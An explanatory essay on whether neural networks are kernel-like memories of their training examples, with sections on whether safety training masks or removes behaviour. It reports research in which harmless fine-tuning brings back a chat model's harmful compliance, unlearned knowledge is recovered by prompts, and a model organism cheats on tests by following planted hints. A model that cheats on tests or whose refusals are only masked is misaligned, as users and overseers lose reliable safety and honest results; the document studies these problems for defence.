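# Is a trained neural network a weighted memory of its examples, and what follows for safety training

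## The question and the concepts it rests on

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers set by training the network on examples instead of writing rules. Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it further so that it declines harmful requests. Researchers disagree about what a network contains after training, and the answer affects what we should expect this further training to have done.

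Suppose a model will explain how to rob a bank, and its developers train it on examples of refusals until it stops. The training may have removed whatever in the network produced the robbery plan, or it may have left all of that in place and added a refusal on top. A tester who reads only the model's answers can't tell which happened.

Further training on harmless examples can remove a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. They then trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After this training, its answer began with a plan for the robbery. The model still refused after the same amount of training on mathematical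 word problems. The 1,600 harmless examples are unlikely to have taught the model to plan robberies, so it presumably already had the ability.

### How a network learns

A network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

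Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. The gradient records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and each step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

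w(new) = w(old) − ε × gradient of the loss at w(old)

Here ε is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Suppose a network has one weight and computes y = w × x, and its only training example pairs x = 2 with the answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so with ε = 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training a language model repeats this step many times, with far more weights. The AI company Anthropic writes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that the arithmetic of the result is fully known but the reasons for its behaviour are not.

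Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and safety training is fine-tuning meant to prevent unwanted behavior. The procedure is much the same in each case. Gradient descent only shifts weights until the loss on the current examples is low, and it has no separate operation for deleting something learned earlier.

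### Predicting from stored examples

The simplest way to predict from examples is to keep them all and look up the closest ones. Suppose a bank has records of past loans, each giving the borrower's salary, the amount, and whether the borrower repaid. A new application is the query, the input for which the method has to produce an output. The bank finds the three most similar past loans and predicts the outcome that most of them had. The method does essentially all its computation when the query arrives. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, explain that it is also called memory-based or example-based classification, because the examples must be in memory at that point.

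A plain majority vote counts every neighbour equally, however close it is. Cunningham and Delany describe one remedy, which gives each neighbour a vote of e^(−d), where d is its distance from the query. If two repaid loans lie at distances 1 and 2 and one defaulted loan lies at distance 0.5, a plain majority predicts repayment. With weighting, the repaid loans' votes are about 0.37 and 0.14 and the defaulted loan's vote is about 0.61, so the prediction is default.

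From here it is a short way to kernels. A kernel is a function K that gives the similarity of two inputs as a number, equal to a dot product in some feature space. In other words, there is some way of turning each input into a list of numbers such that multiplying two lists entry by entry, and adding up the results, yields the similarity. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, stress the practical gain: one can work with the similarities alone and never write the lists down, even when they are infinitely long. A kernel machine is a model whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the query's kernel similarities to the training examples:

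y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

In this formula x is the query, xᵢ is the i-th training example, aᵢ is the weight that example carries, and b is the constant. If every past loan votes, the loan scheme is already a kernel machine: K is e^(−d), aᵢ is +1 for a repaid loan and −1 for a default, and b is zero. (The function e^(−d) qualifies as a kernel if d adds up the differences in salary and amount.)

Hofmann and colleagues work through the example of a classifier that averages the feature-space lists of all the positive examples, does the same for the negative ones, and assigns a query to whichever average is nearer. This rule is a kernel machine in which every training example appears, with weight 1/n₊ for each of the n₊ positive examples and −1/n₋ for each of the n₋ negative ones. But running it in feature space requires keeping only the two averages. The classifier can therefore be correctly described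 either as a weighted sum over all its examples or as a comparison with two summaries of them.

Examples added together like this are called superposed. In the Allen School interview *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos compares this to working out 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9 more quickly as 3 × 21. The answer is the same, but nobody can recover the 5, 7 and 9 from the 21. A superposed memory can therefore give the same answer as a full set of records without holding any record that one could look up or delete.

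### Features

A classical kernel machine relies on a measure of similarity chosen before training. A network may be able to do more than apply a measure fixed in advance. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a particular layer of the network encodes. It also adopts the common working assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, so the further an input's activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the pattern is present. One such pattern might be that a sentence is in French, or that a request is for something harmful.

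The word "feature" has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts the features of interpretability research, which match human concepts but lack a precise mathematical definition, with how deep learning theory uses the term. Theorists start from the tangent kernel. For two inputs, this is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. Two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the weights would change the output on both in the same way. In the theorists' sense, feature learning occurs when the tangent kernel changes during training. This definition is precise, but a network can meet it without anyone knowing what its new features represent. According to *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025), researchers have no agreed definition of feature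 learning.

### The two views

On the exemplar view, a trained network is in effect a weighted memory of its training examples. It answers a query by summing over those examples, weighting each by its similarity to the query. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) bases this view on a theorem and calls the weights "effectively a superposition of the training examples".

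On the feature-learning view, training builds new internal representations, and these explain the network's behaviour. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) cites many experiments in which deep networks seem to build structured representations step by step. Many researchers credit this process for the success of deep networks. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that it also takes them outside the scope of kernel theory, which is most accurate when the tangent kernel barely changes.

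A writer can use kernels to explain neural networks without belonging to the first camp. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, for example, describes feature learning as building a series of kernels, one for each layer, that training adapts to the task.

### Masking and removal

In the model that has stopped explaining robberies, the behaviour may have been masked or removed. Masking means that the behaviour stops on tested inputs, but the mechanism behind it remains and can be reactivated with little effort. Removal means that the mechanism is gone, so restoring the behaviour takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

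Masking may involve only a small change, as a toy network in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows. An output could switch off because its internal score had dropped below the threshold for activating it, even though the score was still informative. Restoring one number, the bias that sets the threshold, to its earlier value brought back part of the output.

In a large model, nobody can point to the one number responsible for a behaviour, so researchers rely on indirect measurements. The method that requires the least work is to test the model on new inputs. Researchers rephrase the request, translate it or put it in a story, then count how often the unwanted answer returns. If it returns, the behaviour was not removed, but its absence is evidence mainly about the inputs tried.

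A second kind of measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations to find out whether some property of the input can be read from them. Cao and colleagues fitted probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models that refuse harmful requests, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. Yet at the last token (word or word fragment) of the request, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where refusal had held.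 So the models that had lost much of their tendency to refuse had kept the distinction on which refusing depends, which researchers could not have learned from refusal rates alone.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Cao and colleagues claim only that the information is readable, and their probes did worse on requests from sources outside the original set. A probe can also fail when the information is still in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give the example of RMU, an unlearning method (one that trains a model to lose particular knowledge) that disturbs the activations on dangerous topics. Probes on the treated models perform poorly, but cleverly worded prompts still extract the knowledge.

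The third measurement is the relearning test, which measures how little further training brings a suppressed behaviour back, compared with a model that never had it. The comparison is essential because, as Deeb and Roger argue, a count of training steps has no reliable baseline: nobody knows how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge and how many would indicate new learning. To avoid this problem, they chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. For knowledge from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy. The retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so it must have uncovered knowledge that was still there.

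Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is stricter than the one above. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has removed the date, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. No one can run that experiment on a large model, and the relearning test is a practical substitute.

Another baseline is a model that never had the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) includes models trained on data filtered to remove medical text, and compares how much fine-tuning each model needs to reach a given level on medical papers. Models that underwent suppression during pretraining needed substantially more fine-tuning than the filtered ones. A suppression method can evidently make a subject harder to learn than it is for a model that was never trained on it, so slow relearning alone does not prove that the knowledge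 is missing.

Masking and removal are best understood as two ends of a scale along which a model can move. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its activations still distinguished proper French sentences from scrambled ones, and it recovered French at once when the researchers brought the language back. The internal distinction faded only with further fine-tuning, after which French was much harder to recover. A tester who only counted French sentences early in that run would have concluded that the French was gone, even though a probe or a relearning test would have indicated that it was intact.

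For a developer, the difference determines how long a good test result remains valid. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a known unwanted behaviour so that it can be studied. Theirs cheated on about 70% of the multiple-choice questions it could otherwise answer correctly, by following planted hints to wrong answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers cut the rate to 5.9%, which a release committee might well accept. The rate rose to 35.5% after retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating, and to 11.1% after training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control either kind of training, and customers routinely fine-tune such models. A company that keeps its weights private can at least repeat its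 tests after each new round of training, provided it knows that the earlier result may no longer hold.

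## The case that a network is a weighted memory of its examples

Domingos stated the exemplar view most plainly in the Allen School interview. He said that gradient descent only memorizes the training examples and then compares new examples with them, a kind of learning that goes back to the 1950s. His theorem covers networks of any design, and the idea behind it holds even for a model small enough to train by hand.

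### Linear models and linear layers

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and computes its output by multiplying each weight by the matching entry of the input and adding the results. It is trained on two examples, the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (1, 1) with target 0. For this model, the gradient of the squared error on an example is the example's input multiplied by twice the error. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds only multiples of (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the weights.

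With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step adds 0.5 × (1, 0), because the output on the first example was 0 instead of 1. The second example contributes nothing yet, since its output was already right. The model now gives 0.5 on both inputs, so the second step adds 0.25 × (1, 0) and subtracts 0.25 × (1, 1). As training continues, the totals settle at 2 and −1:

(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

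For the query (2, 1), multiplying by the trained model's weights gives 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. Comparing the query with the training inputs gives the same answer. Its dot product is 2 with (1, 0) and 3 with (1, 1), and weighting these by the examples' weights, 2 and −1, gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 1. This second calculation is a kernel machine with the dot product as its kernel. The two calculations agree on every query because they are the same sum in a different order. The second example has a weight of −1 even though its target is 0, because its weight is the total correction it caused during training.

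The arithmetic is old. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to a 1964 paper on the perceptron, an early network with a single layer, and apply it to layers inside deep networks. A linear layer multiplies the activations it receives by a table of weights W, and almost every network contains such layers. Each time the layer processes a training input xₜ, gradient descent changes W by a product of two lists: xₜ itself and an error signal eₜ, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times minus the learning rate. After training, the layer's output on a new input x is

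W x = W₀ x + Σₜ (xₜ · x) eₜ

where W₀ is the table of starting weights. The sum has the form of attention, the operation that modern language models use to look things up in the preceding text. Attention compares a query with a set of keys and adds up the values attached to those keys, each in proportion to how well its key matches. Here the keys are all the inputs the layer received in training, and the values are the error signals. Irie and colleagues call this attention unnormalised, because nothing rescales the matches to add up to one. The equation involves no approximation. It also implies that if an input has a dot product of zero with every training input, training has no effect on the layer's output for it.

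Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in this form, since later training adds terms to the sum and never deletes any. They trained a small network for 3,000 steps on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then for 3,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes. Accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45% because the clothing terms interfered with the digit terms, which were all still in the sum. For example, the network labelled one clearly written "1" as a 3, and its last layer gave the most attention to class 3 of the clothing set, which is dresses. Leaving out the clothing terms would have restored the earlier network, but that requires a separate record of those terms, which the final weights do not provide.

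To see which examples a layer draws on, the researchers recorded 384,000 inputs per layer while training a network on the digits alone, and added up the attention that each class of training image received. In the last layer, the class with the highest total matched the network's answer for 84.7% of the test images it classified correctly and 60.1% of those it misclassified. In the first layer, which compares raw pixels, the figures were 75.1% and 49.5%. These totals ignore the error signals, so they capture only half of each term.

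They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and gave it a sentence about an ironclad warship, beginning "Her principal role". The best matches came from articles on other warships, with phrases such as "Her main battery guns". A sentence about the singer Nina Simone that began similarly was not among them. The match evidently depended on the subject as well as the wording, though one small model and a handful of passages are weak evidence about larger models.

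Beyond the first layer, the stored keys are the activations that earlier layers produced from the training examples at that point in training, not the examples themselves. The equation describes each of these layers as a memory of the activations it received, but it does not explain how earlier layers came to encode the examples as they did.

### Domingos's theorem

Domingos treats the network as a whole. Let y be its output on a query x, and let yᵢ be its output on the training example xᵢ. The query isn't used in training, but y still changes because training changes the weights. Domingos tracks that change from the first training step to the last.

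It begins by letting the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that the weights move along a smooth path instead of in jumps. This idealized version of training is called gradient flow. Each weight wⱼ then changes at the rate

dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

where L is the total loss and t is time along the path. The chain rule of calculus converts this into the rate at which the query's output changes. For each weight, multiply how sensitive the output is to that weight by how fast the weight is moving, then add up the results:

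dy/dt = −Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂L/∂wⱼ)

The loss is a sum over the training examples, and each example's share depends on the weights only through the network's output on that example. Write Lᵢ′ for the rate at which the loss rises as yᵢ rises. With half the squared error as the loss, Lᵢ′ is simply the output minus the target. A second use of the chain rule gives ∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ Lᵢ′ (∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ). Substituting this and changing the order of the two sums yields

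dy/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ) = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

The inner sum is the tangent kernel between the query and the training example, here written Kₜ because its value can change as the weights move. At each moment, then, an example pushes the query's output in proportion to its own current error and to its current similarity to the query. Adding up the pushes along the whole path gives the final output:

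y(final) = y(initial) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

One more step puts this into the form of a kernel machine. Define the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the tangent kernel added up along the path, ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, then multiply and divide each term by it:

y(final) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The weight aᵢ is minus the weighted average of Lᵢ′ over training, where the weight at each moment is the tangent kernel at that moment. The term b is the untrained network's output on the query.

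A toy network shows how this works. It computes y = u × v × x, where the weights u and v both start at 0.5. Training on the single example x = 1, with target 1, raises both weights to 1. The gradient of y with respect to the weights is (v × x, u × x), so the tangent kernel between inputs x and x′ is (u² + v²) × x × x′. Between the query x = 3 and the training example, the kernel rises from 1.5 to 6 during training. It is always three times the kernel between the example and itself, so the query's output must rise three times as far as the example's. The example's output rises by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1, so the query's output rises by 2.25, from 0.75 to 3. Calculating the trained network's output directly gives the same result, 1 × 1 × 3 = 3.

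The theorem requires only that the output be a differentiable function of the weights, so the number and arrangement of layers don't matter. Domingos acknowledges that aᵢ and b vary with the query, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, object that this can make the result much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer to stop the proof one line earlier, before the multiplying and dividing. They say it establishes that the network's rate of change at any moment is exactly a kernel machine.

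### What Domingos concludes

The first conclusion concerns the weights, which gradient flow builds by starting from their initial values and adding gradients of the network's output on the training examples, each multiplied by −Lᵢ′. The superposition that Domingos describes is therefore made of the examples' gradients rather than the examples themselves. In the Allen School interview, he explained the practical advantage that a network stores only its weights and compares a new image with all the training images at once, in a single pass. An ordinary kernel machine would have to store the images, which would take up terabytes for a million images of a million pixels each, and compare the new image with each of them in turn.

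On this account, the network's designer contributes the similarity measure. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, which builds in the knowledge that an object is the same wherever it appears. The measure compares gradients, so it can differ greatly from closeness between inputs. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks may be arbitrarily far apart but are all close together in gradient space. So the memory he describes is more flexible than looking up the nearest stored record.

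Domingos also doubts that deep networks discover new representations of their data. The features in his formula are gradients of a function whose form the designer fixed in advance, and he holds that gradient descent merely selects among them. In the Allen School interview he called this bad news for the field and urged researchers to look for better learning algorithms. But his theorem can't establish how much a network's representations change, because the formula holds whether the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, grows fourfold as it did in the toy network above, or changes completely.

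Domingos also argues that the theorem explains why networks are brittle. Kernel methods tend to fail as a query moves away from the stored examples, especially when inputs have many dimensions, so networks should fail in the same way. But this depends on the kernel. A kernel like e^(−d) shrinks toward zero with distance, while the dot product does not. The two-weight model in the first example is an exact kernel machine that uses the dot product, and both of its training examples fit the rule "first entry minus second". On the distant query (200, 100), it still follows that rule and outputs 100. Experiments are needed to determine whether deep networks are brittle for the reason Domingos gives.

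Courtois and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 images to fill in the interior of a shape from its outline. A simple rule solves this task perfectly. A point is inside the shape if a horizontal line drawn to it from the left edge of the image crosses the outline an odd number of times. On new shapes like those in training, the network's filled area overlapped the correct one by 99.8%. On a much more intricate shape the overlap was 51%, so the network had not learned the rule. The researchers take this as support for Domingos's view.

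Their follow-up, however, showed that training can find a rule that holds well outside the examples, though it rarely did in these experiments. They reduced the task to a single row of 128 pixels and built a network whose structure matched the counting rule. Narrow versions never found the rule unless they started very close to it. Once the layers were wide enough, the network learned the rule from 10,000 rows with ten crossings each, and handled rows of twenty crossings with an error of about one in ten million. Even a slight change to the structure stopped it from finding the rule. The failure on intricate shapes is evidence about one network and one dataset, and does not follow from the kernel formula.

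More recent experiments in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) are open to the same doubt. After a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its gradients for those digits formed clear clusters, while its gradients for 5 to 9 did not. The feature-learning view would also lead us to expect this, because nothing in the training required features specific to a 7. In another test, a network trained on all ten handwritten digits had to classify printed ones. Guo and colleagues describe its performance outside the training data as poor, but the results for this test in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, 2026) show 77 correct answers out of 100, when guessing would be expected to give 10.

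In their most convincing example, Guo and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units to compute 2x + 1 on inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit was a ReLU, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. They set one unit's threshold at 2, just beyond the training data. The unit output zero on every training example, so its gradient there was zero and training never adjusted it. Any query above 2 switched it on with its random starting weight unchanged, and the error on test inputs stayed higher than in a network whose thresholds all lay within the data. As in the earlier case of zero dot products, the query's gradient had a component that no training example shared, so training could not correct the output along it.

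### From ideal training to real training

Real training takes steps of finite size, usually on a small random batch of examples at a time. Domingos accounted for batches by letting an example contribute only while it is in the current batch, but he assumed infinitely small steps and left open how well the result holds for finite ones. Most later work on the theorem has tried to answer that question.

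Courtois and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over the actual training steps. They treated the output as a linear function of the weights between steps, which introduces an error proportional to the square of the step size. Over training, these errors add up to the order of Σₖ εₖ², where εₖ is the learning rate at step k. The formula is exact for a linear model, but for other models the guarantee can be weak. In one of their experiments, the network took 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so this sum is 1, and the theorem does not give the constant needed to tell whether the error is large or small. They also extended the formula to networks with several outputs, for which the similarity between two inputs is a table of numbers instead of a single number.

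Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error altogether. They noticed that a training step uses the examples' gradients only at the step's starting point, and then moves the weights in a straight line. The query's gradient, by contrast, keeps changing along that line. So they hold the examples' gradients fixed during each step and average the query's gradient over the line. The change in output over step s is then exactly

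−ε Σᵢ Lᵢ′ (average gradient at x during step s) · (gradient at xᵢ at the start of step s)

They call the similarity in this formula the Exact Path Kernel. The algorithm for computing it follows directly:

1. Load the weights saved at the start of a training step, and compute the gradient of the network's output for each training example.
2. Move from these weights to the next saved weights in many small increments, and average the query's gradient along the way.
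3. Take the dot product of this average with each example's gradient, and multiply it by that example's Lᵢ′ and by −ε.
4. Repeat for every training step, add everything up, and add the initial output.

The procedure reproduced the outputs of a small three-class network to the limit of the computer's precision when it used 100 increments per training step. On the MNIST digits, a single increment, which is equivalent to the earlier discrete formula, left a visible mismatch between the kernel's predictions and the network's. Bell and colleagues needed up to 200 increments per step to get an accurate match. The method takes considerable storage and computation, since one must save the weights at each training step and compute a gradient for every example at each step.

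So far this gives a sum of kernel machines, one per training step. The sum reduces to a single ordinary kernel machine if two conditions hold. The first is that Lᵢ′ stays constant throughout training, so that each example has one fixed weight. Classifiers can meet this condition if their last operation, which turns raw scores into log-probabilities, counts as part of the network. The usual loss is then minus the log-probability of the right answer, and its rate of change is always −1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If that operation counts as part of the loss instead, the condition fails, as it does for squared error. Whether a network is one kernel machine or thousands therefore depends partly on which operations count as part of the network. The errors still shrink as training succeeds, but when the last operation counts as part of the network, they shrink inside the kernel and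 not in the example weights.

The second condition is that the untrained network must give the same output on every input, because otherwise b varies with the query. Bell and colleagues arranged this by initializing all the weights in the last layer to zero, so that a ten-class classifier starts by giving each class a probability of one tenth on any input.

Their kernel handles the gradients of examples and queries differently, so every input needs a tag marking it as one or the other, and the same picture can have different similarities in the two roles. A kernel has to be symmetric, and without the tag this function would not be. Bell and colleagues fault the earlier construction by Chen and colleagues because it breaks the symmetry by putting the size of the training example's Lᵢ′ inside the similarity function.

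Random batches pose a different problem, which Guo and colleagues took up in March 2026. With random batches, two training runs from the same starting weights can end in different places. They approximate the run by a smooth path with random jitter, chosen so that its average behaviour agrees with that of real training up to an error proportional to the learning rate. They then apply the same chain rule as before. The jitter averages out to zero, and what remains is Domingos's formula for the expected output:

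E[y] = y(initial) − E[∫ (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt] + O(ε)

Here E is the average over the random choice of batches, N is the number of training examples, and O(ε) is an error that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate.

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent, and Guo and colleagues also derive versions of the formula for three common refinements of it. Momentum carries part of each step over into the following ones, so the formula compares the query's gradient now with the examples' gradients from earlier, and the older ones count for less. RMSprop takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have recently been large or erratic, so those weights count for less in the kernel. Adam, a widely used method for training language models, combines the two. For Adam, the formula's error is proportional only to the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate to a hundredth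 cuts the error only to a tenth. The proofs also assume a smooth network, which excludes networks with ReLU units except in regions where the same units stay switched on.

An average over many runs may poorly describe the one model that a developer releases. In a talk in June 2026, Morel presented a bound on how far a single run's output can differ from the average. The bound grows exponentially with the length of training, so for a long run it may allow large differences. He also presented corrections that reduce the remaining error to the order of the learning rate squared. One is again a weighted sum over the examples, with a similarity measure that accounts for the curvature of the loss. The other comes from the randomness of the batches and is not a dot product between the gradients of the query and an example, although Morel counts it as part of the same interpolation structure.

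### The kernel after training

These formulas use the kernel that training produced, so researchers can look at how it changes. Guo and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a circle from points inside it. For several chosen points, they found the 100 training points with the most similar gradients. As training went on, these neighbours came increasingly from the chosen point's own class, whereas the nearest points by ordinary distance came from both classes. The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Before training, similarities between images varied with little relation to category. Afterwards, they were high within a category and close to zero between categories.

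This leads Guo and colleagues to a version of the exemplar view that differs from the one Domingos put forward in 2020. They still regard the network as a memory, and Morel sums up the idea as "Training as memory", with errors stored along the path of the weights and retrieved by similarity. But they call it a "feature-space memory", because it holds the examples in terms of features that training has reshaped. Someone can hold this version and still accept that networks learn representations.

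In Bell and colleagues' three-class network, the training examples that contributed most to an answer were not simply the closest ones, and examples near the boundary between two classes contributed somewhat more than the rest. They found that most of the contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. They conclude that most of training goes into fitting a transformation of the input space, drawn from a wide range of examples, and that the remaining calculation is trivial. This transformation is very close to what the feature-learning view calls a learned representation, and they arrived at it from a formula that expresses the network exactly as a sum over its examples.

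## Whether the kernel equivalence says anything about networks

A formula that fits both the exemplar view and the feature-learning view may be vacuous. It could be true of every network, whatever the network has learned, and so be no help in deciding between the two views. A critic could make this objection by denying that the formula is a kernel machine, by doubting that it covers the way developers actually train networks, or by accepting the formula and asking what anyone learns from it.

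### Weights that depend on the query

As Domingos admits, the weights aᵢ and the term b in his formula change with the query, but are fixed in an ordinary kernel machine. This difference matters because he obtains aᵢ by multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel, and the algebra would work equally well with any other quantity that is never zero.

If the weights may depend on the query, the formula fits any measure of similarity, so the fit is not evidence for any particular measure. In the toy network y = u × v × x, training on the single example raised the output on any query x by 0.75 × x. If we replace the path kernel with a similarity of 1 between every pair of inputs and set the example's weight to 0.75 × x, the sum still gives the right output for every query, although the similarity contributes nothing.

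Domingos mentions the alternative of moving the error term Lᵢ′ inside the similarity, so that every example has the weight −1. But the similarity then includes the error on only one of its two inputs, so it is no longer symmetric and no longer a kernel. Courtois and colleagues avoid the problem by calling only the output's rate of change a kernel machine. At any moment of training, the examples' weights are their current errors, which don't depend on the query, and the tangent kernel is a true kernel. The output itself is the accumulated result of a long series of kernel machines, each with its own kernel and weights.

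Bell and colleagues do derive a single kernel machine with fixed weights, but their conditions on the loss and on the starting outputs restrict some uses much more than others. The condition on the loss is mild for classifiers and language models, which normally train on the log-probability of the right answer. Bell and colleagues leave open which other losses would qualify. If the untrained network's output varies across inputs, one can replace b with an average, but the formula is then approximate. The error depends on how much the starting outputs vary, and small starting weights keep it small.

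Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from a pretrained model whose outputs vary enormously between queries, so b makes up most of the output. Meeting the condition would require counting from the start of pretraining and having the weights from every step since. Bell and colleagues saved every step for their small digit classifier, but this is hardly practical for a large language model, so the equivalence holds there only in principle.

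### Large steps, momentum and Adam

Domingos's theorem covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whether on all the examples at once or on random batches, and he left further variants open. Developers take steps of finite size and usually train large models with Adam or a relative of it. The exact formula for finite steps and the formulas that Guo and colleagues derived for momentum, RMSprop and Adam already address much of this difference. Bell and colleagues say that their construction extends to any method that moves the weights by combining gradients from subsets of the training data. Reusing earlier gradients only adds terms for the earlier steps.

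Ordinary use of Adam falls just outside the assumptions of the theorem for Adam. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and the proof assumes that these averages reach back over more and more steps as the learning rate shrinks. Guo and colleagues note that, in practice, developers hold the setting for the gradient average at a constant such as 0.9.

Even so, this objection is probably the weakest. The chain rule applies to any method of updating the weights, so a new training method changes the measure of similarity but not the form of the sum. The problem is that the formula extends so easily because it assumes so little about the network.

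### A kernel that nobody knows until training ends

Suppose a program outputs 1 for prime numbers and 0 for all others. We can define the similarity of two numbers as 1 if both are prime and 0 otherwise. This is a valid kernel because it is the product of the program's outputs on the two numbers. A kernel machine with 7 as its only stored example, a weight of 1, and b equal to zero then classifies every number correctly. But this doesn't show that the program works by remembering 7. The machine's ability to recognize primes comes entirely from the kernel, and we can't write down that kernel without already having the program.

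The same trick turns any function that is nonzero on at least one stored example into a kernel machine. So the statement that a trained network equals some kernel machine is uninformative by itself. Domingos's theorem is more informative because it specifies a particular kernel, built from the network's gradients along the path of training. But that kernel can be computed only after training, and it may hold most of what the network learned. In Bell and colleagues' version, the loss fixes the example weights, so they acknowledge that "nearly all of the information used by the network" is in the kernel.

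Their kernel is not unique either. They average the query's gradient along a straight line between two saved sets of weights, but note that other routes are equally valid, such as changing the weights one at a time. Every route gives the same total change in output, but the credit given to each example can differ. Suppose the output on a query is u × v, and in one training step example A moves u from 0.5 to 1 while example B moves v from 0.5 to 1. The output rises by 0.75. Along the straight line, each example gets credit for 0.375. If u moves first, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.5. The difference shrinks as the steps get smaller, but for steps of ordinary size the formula does not determine how much of an answer each example is responsible for.

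One point in favour of the path kernel is that researchers can measure it, and the results can be surprising. Domingos expected networks to be brittle because the similarity to stored examples would fade as a query moved away from them. In Bell and colleagues' three-class network, the kernel values mostly grew with distance from the training data. When they used the kernel to estimate uncertainty, the estimates became more confident further out. This fits the familiar tendency of neural networks to be overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. The researchers therefore learned something about the network by measuring the kernel, and it counted against one of the conclusions Domingos drew from the theorem.

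### A rule and a lookup table

The proof uses only the chain rule and integration, and it doesn't depend on what the network computes. The formula therefore holds whether a network has learned a general rule or a table of answers, so it cannot be evidence that networks memorize.

The experiments of Courtois and colleagues illustrate this point, although the researchers interpret them differently. The rule that solves their shape-filling task is to check whether the number of crossings so far is odd, and a network can carry out this rule exactly. For two pixels u and v that are each 0 or 1, max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u) equals 1 when exactly one of them is lit, and two ReLU units can compute it. Applying this operation to pairs of pixels, then repeatedly to pairs of results, handles a row of 128 pixels in seven rounds.

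A wide enough network with this structure learned the rule in training. With extra layers between the existing ones, the network instead learned a good approximation that got worse as the rows became more complicated. After training on rows with ten crossings, its error was about one in 10,000 on rows with four crossings, one in 1,000 on rows with ten, and one in 100 on rows with twenty. Gradient descent produced both networks, and the same kind of sum over training examples describes both. They differ in whether the kernel built during training agrees with the rule, which the theorem doesn't cover.

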